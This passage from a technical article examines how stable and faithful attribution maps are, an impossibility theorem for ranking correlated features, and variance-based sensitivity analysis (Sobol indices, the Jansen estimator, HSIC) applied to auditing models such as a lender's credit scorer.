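| Training recipe | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet50, Swin-T) | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
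| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

In the first row, the two networks' gradient maps shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after it, so nearly four fifths still differed. The Grad-CAM maps looked alike, but most of their highest-scoring pixels also differed.

Ye and Farnia also measured the plain distance between maps. As σ grew, the two networks' maps moved steadily closer to each other and further from their unsmoothed versions. They moved closer partly because averaging gradients of opposite sign shrinks all the scores, and therefore the distance between the maps. This shrinking has less effect on structural similarity and overlap, which peaked at a particular σ rather than continuing to improve as σ grew.

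Smoothing also doesn't always help. When Woerl and colleagues added SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio rose for all three of their architectures on CIFAR-10 but for none on Imagenette.

Ye and Farnia conclude that fidelity matters more for debugging a misclassification, while stability matters more for discovering a general phenomenon. Auditing a deployed model is closer to debugging, so agreement with other networks is a poor reason to choose a large σ.

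### Training a model to have steadier maps

A developer can train the model differently instead of smoothing the explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) tested adversarial training, which at each step finds the small change to the image that most increases the model's error and trains on the altered image. It also tested a version with an added block that blurs the feature maps after the network's first layers.

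Adversarial training concentrated the attribution maps on fewer pixels and made them more similar before and after noise was added to the image. Blurring the feature maps increased this similarity further. But relative output stability, where lower values are better, got worse.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
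| CIFAR-10, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Blurring recovered between 5% and 79% of the loss, and ordinary training remained best in every row of the table. However, a later table gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for CIFAR-10, which would beat ordinary training. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a simple local average also beat ordinary training on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across retrainings, so the smallest differences could easily be due to the random seed.

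They interpret the worse values as a sign that the explanations fluctuate while the output hardly changes. The measure may be partly responsible, because it divides by the change in the output, which adversarial training is designed to keep small. Suppose the scores change by 20% in both models, and the output changes by 2 in the ordinary model and by 1 in the robust one. The robust model's result is then twice as bad, although its explanation is just as steady. Concentrated maps also have more scores near zero, where even a tiny change is a large percentage change.

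The steadier maps come from a less accurate model. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when blurring was added. In a study of 65 graduate students using images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average rating for trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary training to 3.14 for the blurred version, even though the blurred models were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. An auditor should therefore not treat clean-looking maps as a sign of a better model.

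### The impossibility theorem for correlated features

In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues proved that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. They define the three terms as follows:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
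- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients and SHAP.)

Models A and B are enough to illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put either x₁ or x₂ first, and a stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models. If that feature is x₁, the ranking is not faithful to B, whose attributions are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂. Putting x₂ first fails for A in the same way.

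Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the language Lean. The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its main assumption, which is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. No single ranking can match two models that disagree, whatever the correlation. Their definition of stability is also very strict, since the ranking can't depend on the model at all. The important question is how often equally good models disagree.

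Caraker and colleagues argue that if the training algorithm has no built-in preference between features, retrained models will inevitably disagree about which feature in a correlated pair ranks higher. Their proof gives each order a probability of one half, but this follows only if swapping the two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, which correlation alone doesn't ensure. In their tumor data, the largest perimeter and largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance flipped in only 2%. They themselves conclude from this that instability requires both correlation and similar importance.

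It is unclear how similar in importance features must be for their order to flip. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped 40% of the time when the features' true effects differed by 0.5, but in a finer simulation at the same correlation, flips stopped once the difference reached 0.2.

A flip can also be trivial. The theorem applies to scores of 0.501 and 0.499 just as it does to scores of 0.9 and 0.1. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, a simplified theory predicts that boosted trees use the favored one 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

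To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in its less common order by more than 10% of the models. In their introduction, they claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, which the survey did not measure. They also call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but a sample that small can also make a stable pair look unstable. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the 10% threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such independent pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time.

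### Ways out of the theorem

An auditor of one deployed model doesn't need attributions to be stable across retraining. The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of that model's features, and a retrained version is irrelevant if nobody deployed it. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the set of possible models rather than a single deployed one. Yet they also call SHAP audits for reliance on stand-ins for protected attributes "provably unreliable", and write that the conclusion depends on the seed, "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". This is wrong for a deployed model, because a different seed changes the reliance itself. Two auditors of models trained with different seeds could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

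Making training deterministic only appears to remove the disagreement. XGBoost, the boosted-tree software in these experiments, gave identical rankings in all 50 runs when it used every row and column. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained on different random subsets of the rows, 45 of the 435 pairs in the tumor data were unstable. A company that refits its model on new data would face the same variation.

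For an auditor of a training process, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the features' absolute SHAP values over many retrained models and reports a tie when it can't separate two features. The test for a tie is

Z = |average gap| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the gap across M models, and the features tie if Z is below 1.96. With only five models, a low Z may just mean that the auditor trained too few to detect a real gap.

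DASH also needs more models than its headline results suggest. For the largest perimeter and largest area, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 30% when averaging over 25 models, and zero when averaging over 50. But Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models for this test, so every average of 50 probably used the same models, in which case the flip rate would be zero regardless of how stable the method is. Their formula implies that this pair needs about 120 models to reach a 5% flip rate.

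A developer could also remove one of the correlated features, but this changes the model and may discard useful information. Caraker and colleagues prove that switching to a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations does not help when the features have equal effects.

They also suggest reporting a total score for each group of correlated features. In both A and B, the scores for x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, so the total is faithful to both models and stable across them. This works well if the features are two measurements of the same thing, but it doesn't help if one is income and the other is a postcode that the lender must not use, because the auditor then needs to know how much the model relies on each.

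## How variance-based sensitivity analysis works

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a large network, so most tests so far could only compare attributions with each other. Researchers who simulate rivers, power plants or the climate have a similar problem. Their models are too complicated to understand by reading them, many of the inputs are known only roughly, and governments make decisions based on the results. These researchers developed sensitivity analysis to find out which uncertain inputs cause the uncertainty in a model's output.

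*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations in machine learning are a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers redeveloped some of its tools without fully crediting the earlier work. It distinguishes local analysis, which examines one point in the input space, from global analysis, which varies all the inputs at once. A plain gradient is local, while variance-based sensitivity analysis is global.

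### From a question to a set of model runs

A variance-based analysis has six steps:

1. State the question.
2. Give every input a probability distribution.
3. Draw a sample of input combinations from those distributions.
4. Run the model on each combination.
5. Split the variance of the outputs among the inputs and their combinations.
6. Report each share with an interval for its sampling error.

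Analysts usually use variance-based sensitivity analysis for either "factor prioritization", which means finding the inputs that matter most, or "factor fixing", which means finding inputs that matter so little that they could be held constant. An auditor would use factor prioritization to check whether a model relies on income more than on collateral, and factor fixing to show that a model does not use the postcode.

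Suppose an auditor asks which inputs explain the differences between applicants' scores in the lender's model, 10 · min(income, collateral) + 8 · min(years, 1). The auditor assumes that income, collateral and years are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and that all inputs, including the unused postcode, are independent.

The sample points can be random or quasi-random. Quasi-random points are generated by an algorithm that spreads them more evenly than chance would. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, recommend them as the safest choice for a model whose behavior is unknown, although random points can be more accurate when interactions are important.

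### How the variance is split

An analyst could plot the sampled applicants' scores against their incomes, cut the plot into narrow vertical strips, and average the scores in each strip. If the averages differ a lot, income matters on its own. The first-order index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all the scores:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output and Xᵢ is input i. The index is also the share by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if we fixed Xᵢ at its true value.

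The total index starts from the opposite situation. The analyst fixes every input except Xᵢ, measures how much the output still varies, and averages the result over all the values at which the other inputs could have been fixed:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. An input with a total index of 0 has no effect on the output anywhere in the assumed distribution, except perhaps at values that have no probability of occurring.

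Both indices come from a single decomposition. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', after whom they are often called Sobol indices, wrote the model as a sum:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the average output. Each fᵢ is the effect of one input alone, and each fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two inputs beyond their separate effects. Every term after f₀ averages to zero over each of its own inputs. If the inputs are independent, this makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The first-order index for xᵢ is the share of the output variance that comes from fᵢ, and the total index is the sum of the shares from every term that contains xᵢ.

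A model with ten inputs has 1,023 such terms, 45 of them for pairs, so analysts usually report only the first-order and total indices. The gap between an input's two indices is the share of variance in which it takes part through interactions. The lender's model gives:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Collateral | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Years | 0.23 | 0.23 |
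| Postcode | 0 | 0 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 of the variance comes from the interaction between income and collateral, since each affects the score only when it is the smaller of the two. The total indices add up to 1.15 because they count this interaction once for each input.

### The Jansen estimator

For most models nobody can work out these variances with algebra, so analysts estimate them from model runs. Michiel Jansen's estimator, published in 1999, uses the fact that half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. It works like this:

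1. Draw two tables of inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i from B. Call this copy Aᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and all the copies.
4. Compute

T̂ᵢ = (1/2N) Σᵥ [f(A)ᵥ − f(Aᵢ)ᵥ]² / V

Ŝᵢ = 1 − (1/2N) Σᵥ [f(B)ᵥ − f(Aᵢ)ᵥ]² / V

where v counts the rows and V is the estimated variance of the output. Matching rows of A and Aᵢ differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs is due to that input, alone or in interactions. Matching rows of B and Aᵢ have only input i in common, so their differences are due to everything else.

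Suppose a row of A has income 0.8, collateral 1.5 and 0.5 years, and the matching row of B has income 1.6, collateral 0.4 and 1.2 years. The applicant in A scores 12. Replacing only the income with B's value raises the score to 19, so this row contributes 7² = 49 to the sum for income. Replacing only the collateral gives a score of 8, and replacing only the years gives 16, so the row contributes 4² = 16 to the sum for each of those inputs. Replacing the postcode doesn't change the score in any row, so its estimated total index is exactly 0 for any sample size.

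An analysis with d inputs uses d + 2 tables, so it takes N(d + 2) model runs. For the lender's four inputs and N = 5,000, that is 30,000 runs.

### The Ishigami function

Sensitivity analysts test their estimators on functions whose indices they can calculate exactly. One of the most common is the Ishigami function:

f(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

The general form has two constants, a and b, set here to the usual values of 7 and 0.1. All three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −π and π.

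The input x₂ appears only in the second term. Since 7 sin² x₂ = 3.5 − 3.5 cos 2x₂, that term's variance is 3.5²/2 = 6.13. The other two terms combine into sin x₁ · (1 + 0.1x₃⁴), which averages to zero, so its variance is the average of its square, 7.72. The output's total variance is 13.84.

To find the first-order index of x₁, we average over the other inputs. The average of x₃⁴ is π⁴/5 = 19.5, which leaves 3.5 + 2.95 sin x₁, with a variance of 2.95²/2 = 4.35. For x₃, averaging over x₁ turns sin x₁ into zero and leaves 3.5 whatever the value of x₃, so the first-order variance of x₃ is 0. The remaining variance, 13.84 − 6.13 − 4.35 ≈ 3.37, comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₃.

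| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.24 |

x₃ contributes to almost a quarter of the variance, but an analyst who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that it has no effect. In a scatterplot of the output against x₃, the average output stays level across the range of x₃, but the points spread out much further toward both ends.

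Gradients miss x₃ too if the audited input has x₃ = 0. The plain gradient is

∂f/∂x₃ = 0.4 x₃³ sin x₁

which is 0 at x₃ = 0 for every x₁. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad gives

0.4 (x₃³ + 3σ²x₃) · e^(−σ²/2) · sin x₁

which is also 0 there, for every σ. For small changes this is a fair description. With x₁ = π/2, raising x₃ from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.006 to the output, but raising it to 3 adds 8.1. A larger σ does not help SmoothGrad detect this, even when the noise covers the function's whole range, because the slopes on either side of zero cancel, as they did for x². SmoothGrad-Squared avoids this and gives x₃ a positive score whenever there is any noise.

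The comparison with gradients is not entirely fair, because a total index describes a whole distribution of inputs and an attribution usually describes a single input. If we centered narrow distributions on the same point, the total index of x₃ would also be close to 0. An auditor who asks why a particular applicant was refused therefore cannot simply use a Sobol index instead of an attribution.

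### Testing estimators and their intervals

The analyst can compute a bootstrap interval for an index without running the model again, by resampling the N rows and keeping each row's d + 2 outputs together. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022) did this for the Ishigami function in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, with 5,000 quasi-random rows, 25,000 model runs and 1,000 resamples.

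| Index | True value | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, x₁ | 0.314 | 0.316 | 0.274 to 0.355 |
| First-order, x₂ | 0.442 | 0.446 | 0.412 to 0.480 |
| First-order, x₃ | 0 | 0.007 | −0.026 to 0.039 |
| Total, x₁ | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.520 to 0.599 |
| Total, x₂ | 0.442 | 0.444 | 0.425 to 0.462 |
| Total, x₃ | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.232 to 0.257 |

All six intervals contain the true value, but a single analysis is weak evidence of their coverage. If each interval had only an 85% chance of containing it and their errors were independent, all six would still do so 38% of the time. To measure coverage, an analyst would have to repeat the analysis several hundred times, with a fresh sample each time, and count how often the intervals miss the true value.

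The intervals may be too wide. Every estimate is within half a standard error of the true value, which would be surprising if the standard errors were right. This is probably because quasi-random points reduce the real error, while the bootstrap treats the rows as independent random draws. Intervals that are too wide make an auditor more cautious than necessary, which is better than making the auditor overconfident.

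A second test by Mohammadi and colleagues shows that the known answer used to check an estimator can be wrong. Their function is 3x₁² + x₂x₃ − 2x₄, with every input uniform between 0 and 1. For x₂, they list a true first-order index of 0 and a true total index of 0.041. The first-order index cannot be 0, because x₃ averages one half and the average output therefore rises with x₂. The correct values are 0.018 and 0.024. Their estimates, 0.018 and 0.023, are close to these, and the interval for the total index ran from 0.022 to 0.025. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the estimates as close to the true values they list, without noticing that this interval excludes the listed total index. The error was in the hand calculation, and readers can find it only because the report includes the function, the estimates and the intervals.

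A few fixed test functions also cannot show how an estimator performs on other models. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) therefore generated test functions at random by combining ten types of curve with random weights and interactions. The functions had between 3 and 100 inputs, and each estimator used roughly 10 to 1,000 model runs. Across thousands of tests, they compared the input rankings from eight estimators of the total index with rankings from a much larger sample.

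The best four estimators, including Jansen's, had a median rank correlation of about 0.9 with the reference ranking. Three others had about 0.35, and the worst had about 0.2. Jansen's ranking was almost perfect once there were 40 to 60 runs per input. Some estimators often gave total indices below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for the true value. Jansen's total index cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares. One estimator, by Razavi and Gupta, was among the best at ranking inputs but sometimes gave values wrong by more than 100, so an accurate ranking does not guarantee accurate values.

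The reference values came from Jansen's estimator with 2,048 rows, since nobody could calculate the exact indices of so many random functions. This may favor Jansen's estimator slightly but is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.35 and 0.9.

All eight estimators estimate the same quantity, so a test can show that some are better than others. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients may disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities.

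Puy, Becker and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis on their benchmark, treating its settings as inputs and the estimators' accuracy as the output. The choice of accuracy measure alone accounted for 20% to 30% of the variance in how well the estimators ranked inputs. An auditor could analyze an explainer the same way, with the noise level, baseline and random seed as inputs and a feature's attribution as the output. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how to include a seed as an extra input. Its total index is the share of variance that would remain if every other input were fixed. The results would depend on the probabilities the auditor assigned to each noise level or baseline, and there is rarely a good basis for choosing them.

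### The indices depend on the input distributions

If the inputs of the Ishigami function follow normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations as before, the indices change completely:

| Input | Total index, uniform inputs | Total index, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| x₃ | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The function is the same, but x₃ moves from last place to second because normal distributions occasionally produce values of x₃ well beyond π, where x₃⁴ is very large. The input distribution is a specification choice, like the noise level in SmoothGrad, so a bootstrap interval does not reflect this change in ranking.

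Suppose the auditor of the lender's model assumes that collateral lies between 2 and 4 instead of between 0 and 2. Collateral then never limits anyone's score, so its total index falls from 0.46 to 0, while the first-order index of income rises from 0.31 to 0.83. Each analysis is correct for its own population of applicants. But if the real applicants include people with little collateral, a company could hide the model's reliance on it by choosing the higher range. The auditor should therefore set the distributions, ideally from records of real applicants, and report them with the results.

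### Independent inputs and variance as a summary

The standard decomposition assumes independent inputs, but real applicants' incomes and collateral are probably correlated. If a model adds two inputs that have equal variances and a correlation of 0.98, each gets a first-order index of 0.99, so the shares add up to nearly 2. Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley value to the output's variance, are one remedy. If the analyst instead ignores the correlation and samples the inputs independently, the shares add up to 1, but they partly reflect combinations of income and collateral that no real applicant has.

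Variance can also be a poor summary of what matters when the output has a very skewed distribution or several peaks, as Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues warn. Another problem for auditors is that variance gives little weight to a large effect on a few people. Suppose the lender takes 10 points from every applicant in certain postcodes, where 1% of applicants live. With income, collateral and years between 0 and 2, this rule adds 0.99 to a variance of 28.9, so the postcode gets a total index of 0.033. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, mention 5% as a possible cut-off below which an analyst may treat an input as having no influence. An auditor using this cut-off would clear the model even though it penalizes 1% of applicants for where they live.

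Other indices compare whole distributions instead of variances. One of them, the delta index, is defined by Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, as

δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ)| dy]

where p(y) is the density of the output and p(y | Xᵢ) is its density once the analyst fixes Xᵢ. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the postcode rule, it would be at most 0.02, because it also averages over all the applicants whom the rule leaves alone. The auditor would do better to test whether the total index is exactly 0. In this case that is easy, since a single pair of rows that differ only in postcode and get different scores proves that the model uses it.

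### Cost and a cheaper bound from gradients

The method takes N(d + 2) model runs, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of inputs, d. With N = 5,000, a credit model with 30 features needs 160,000 runs, which is practical for a small model but not for a simulation that takes an hour per run. With N = 1,000, a color image with 150,528 values would need about 150 million runs, so researchers who compute indices for images usually group the pixels.

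When a simulation is slow, analysts often fit a fast statistical model, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs and analyze the emulator instead. The indices then describe the emulator, which may differ from the original simulation. This is a serious drawback for an audit if the emulator smooths over a rare rule like the postcode penalty.

Gradients offer a cheaper way to rule inputs out. Roustant and colleagues study a bound of the form

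Tᵢ ≤ C · E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(Y)

where C depends only on the distribution of xᵢ. For a neural network, one backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs at once, so the number of runs does not grow with d. If the bound for an input is below a chosen cut-off, so is its total index.

For a normal distribution, C is the variance σ². The average squared gradient in SmoothGrad-Squared, multiplied by σ² and divided by the variance of the noisy outputs, is therefore an upper bound on the feature's total index in that neighborhood. A low bound is good evidence that the feature has little influence there. This doesn't apply to models with jumps, such as decision trees, because the gradient doesn't capture the jumps.

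A high bound is much less informative. For f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 4x₂ at x₁ = 0, with σ = 0.1, the bounds are 0.77 for x₁ and 0.91 for x₂, while the total indices are 0.09 and 0.91. The sine term makes the squared gradient of x₁ large but changes the output little. The bounds for the Ishigami function are even worse, at 2.2 for x₁, 7.1 for x₂ and 3.2 for x₃. They rule nothing out, because a share of variance can't exceed 1. They also rank the three inputs in the wrong order.

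### What published analyses actually do

*The future of sensitivity analysis* cites guidelines that treat sensitivity analysis as a requirement for good modeling practice, but many published analyses fall short of the procedure described here. For their 2019 review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues took the twenty most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis from each of 19 fields, covering 2012 to 2017, and had 280 left after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers.

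They found that 34% varied one input at a time while holding the others fixed, 41% used a global method, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. They counted any approach that moves inputs together as global, even a visual inspection of scatterplots, so the share that computed Sobol indices must be lower than 41%.

Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, because each input has the same effect everywhere, but it can fail completely for other models. Suppose an analyst starts the Ishigami function at (0, 0, 0) and moves each input in turn to −π and π. The output is 0 every time, so the analyst would conclude that no input matters, although the output has a variance of 13.84. The method also leaves most combinations of inputs untested. In ten dimensions, all the points it can reach lie within a sphere that fills 0.25% of the space of possible inputs. Saltelli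 and colleagues count derivatives at a single point as a one-at-a-time method, so their criticism also applies to a plain gradient used to make claims about a model's general behavior.

The review also gives several other percentages. Its abstract says that 42% of highly cited papers fail to explore the input space properly. This figure seems to come from adding up the results for each field, which counts some papers more than once, and leaving out papers with no clear sensitivity analysis. The conclusion says that up to 65% of the papers used inadequate methods. In the 2017 preprint, Saltelli and colleagues show the calculation. They found 57 papers that varied one input at a time in a nonlinear model, and another 125 in which either the method or the model's linearity was unclear. Counting all 182 as flawed gives 65%, and counting only the 57 with a demonstrated error gives 20%. The true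 share is probably somewhere in between.

The reviewers advocate global methods and divided the papers among themselves, so some of their classifications may be debatable. But they chose highly cited papers, which ought to be better than average, so typical practice could be worse.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor practice. Many modelers have little training in statistics, and the effect of changing one input is easy to interpret. Moving many inputs together is more likely to crash the model, which is also why a global analysis so often uncovers bugs. An honest analysis may also produce a range of outcomes too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned it, which tempts modelers to "massage" the input ranges until the result looks acceptable. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the assumed uncertainties to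 reach a desired result. An auditor who receives a company's own sensitivity analysis should make the same check before reading the indices.

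## Sensitivity indices applied to neural networks

Computing Sobol indices for every value in a color image would take about 150 million model runs. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) cut this to a few thousand by dividing the image into squares and treating the brightness of each square as one input. They designed the method for people who can run a model but cannot see inside it, as is the case for many auditors.

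### The Sobol attribution method

The method explains one prediction at a time:

1. Lay an 11 × 11 grid over the image. A mask is a list of 121 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each square.
2. Draw two tables of 32 masks from a quasi-random sequence, and mix them into the 121 further tables that the Jansen estimator needs.
3. Apply each mask by multiplying the pixels in every square by that square's number. A 1 leaves the square unchanged and a 0 turns it black.
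4. Run the classifier on all the masked images, which takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs.
5. Compute the total index of each square, and enlarge the grid of indices smoothly to the size of the image.

Fel and colleagues tested faithfulness mainly with the deletion score. They replaced pixels with gray, starting with those that had the highest attribution scores, and tracked how fast the classifier's score for the class fell. A faster fall gives a lower deletion score. The table gives averages over 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

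| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sobol, first-order index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index did better than SmoothGrad on ResNet50V2 but worse on the other three classifiers. It did better than RISE, which also works by masking, on all four with half as many runs, so it is an improvement for auditors without access to gradients.

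The Sobol method does less well on the insertion score, which is measured by adding pixels to a gray image. Higher scores are better, and on ResNet50V2 it scored 0.370, against 0.445 for SmoothGrad, 0.524 for Grad-CAM and 0.546 for RISE. Fel and colleagues put these results in a supplement, arguing that insertion tests the classifier on images far from the original. But their own masks also produce such images, since they darken the average square by half.

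For text, words with mask values below 0.5 were removed and the rest were kept. Up to 20 words were then deleted from each of 1,000 film reviews, in order of importance. Simple occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. On BERT, a transformer, it scored 0.531 (lower is better), well ahead of the total index at 0.662 and SmoothGrad at 0.682. A signed version of the Sobol method scored 0.598.

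Fel and colleagues blame the masks, which removed half of the words on average and therefore often destroyed the sentence's meaning. When they removed only 5% of the words, the signed version improved to 0.527, about level with occlusion. In a sentence of 20 words, such a mask removes one word on average, which makes the method close to occlusion. The share of words to remove is a specification choice, and here it mattered more than the choice between the Sobol method and SmoothGrad.

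### How certain a single explanation is

Fel and colleagues do not give an interval for any single explanation, and their short code listing returns only 121 scores. They do test convergence by comparing each explanation with one from 10,000 runs of the same method. On 500 photographs, the average rank correlation for their method was 0.8 after 1,000 runs and 0.97 after 7,000, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for RISE.

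This test used a 7 × 7 grid, so its results are better than the default settings would give. With 49 squares, 7,000 runs provide 137 rows of masks, while the default 3,936 runs on the larger grid provide only 32. On the smaller grid, 32 rows take about 1,600 runs, for which the correlation would be between 0.8 and 0.97. Quasi-random sequences are also usually deterministic. If the 7,000-run explanation and the reference both started at the beginning of the same sequence, the 7,000-run explanation shared 70% of its rows with the reference, which would raise the correlation.

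We can estimate the sampling error in a simple case. Suppose the output is a sum of 121 equal contributions, each proportional to the brightness of one square. Every first-order and total index is then 1/121, or 0.008. With 32 rows of ordinary random masks, the standard error of a total index is about 0.002, or 20% of its value. With that relative error, two squares with estimates of 0.020 and 0.024 would be indistinguishable. The errors are probably larger for a real network, because a few masks can cause most of the change in its output.

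The first-order estimates are far worse. Even after removing the part of the error that all squares share, which does not affect the ranking, the standard error is about 0.03, four times the index itself. This undermines one conclusion of Fel and colleagues, who take the first-order index's poor deletion scores as a sign that interactions between regions are critical. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order index did worse than deleting pixels in random order, which looks more like sampling noise than missing interactions.

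An analyst could bootstrap the 32 existing rows, but with so few rows the interval would probably be somewhat too narrow. Bootstrapping is routine in other fields. *Dominant ionic currents in rabbit ventricular action potential dynamics* (2025), a study of heart cells, uses the same Jansen estimator and reports 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples. But machine-learning researchers are not the only ones who leave intervals out. The sensitivity-analysis software by Puy and colleagues returns single values unless the user asks for a bootstrap. It can also compute the index of a dummy input that the model does not contain, which shows how large an index can get by chance.

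Narrow intervals require many model runs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a project on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, and applies Sobol indices to the detectors' settings. Its rule is to draw more samples if an interval exceeds about 10% of the estimate. In initial tests, the intervals exceeded this limit almost every time, and the project switched to simpler comparisons of variance. In the example with 121 equal squares, meeting the limit would take about 540 rows, or 66,000 runs for one photograph.

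### Later methods

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced the Sobol index with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. They use a 7 × 7 grid and masks that keep or blacken each square with equal probability. After p runs, the score for square i is

tr(KHLH) / (p − 1)²

Table K records which pairs of masks agree about square i, L records how similar the outputs are for each pair, and H subtracts the averages. The score is high if masks that agree about the square also tend to produce similar outputs. Every run provides information about every square, so the method needs only p runs instead of p(d + 2).

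With 1,536 runs on ResNet50, HSIC had a deletion score of 0.105, against 0.121 for the Sobol method, and an insertion score of 0.481, against 0.370. HSIC was also three times as fast. But the grid and the type of mask changed along with the measure, so the comparison does not show which change caused the improvement. Novello and colleagues seem to have copied the Sobol scores from the earlier paper instead of running the method again, because all eight deletion and insertion scores match to three decimals even though one experiment used 1,000 photographs and the other 2,000.

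SmoothGrad's scores do differ between the two papers. Its deletion score on VGG16 was 0.106 in 2021, slightly better than the Sobol method's 0.109, but 0.128 in 2022, clearly worse. Gaps of one or two hundredths are therefore weak evidence of which method is more faithful. Novello and colleagues report error bars for their average scores, but again not for individual explanations.

An HSIC of zero is also weaker evidence than a total index of zero that a feature has no effect. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two squares is visible and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether one square is visible doesn't help predict the output, so both squares have an HSIC of 0, but both have a total index of 1. The total index is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to rule out a feature's influence.

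Other researchers changed the inputs or the estimator. *FACE* (2025) applies the total index and the Jansen estimator to concepts that it extracts from a network's activations. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) emulates the classifier with a polynomial and computes the indices from the polynomial's coefficients.

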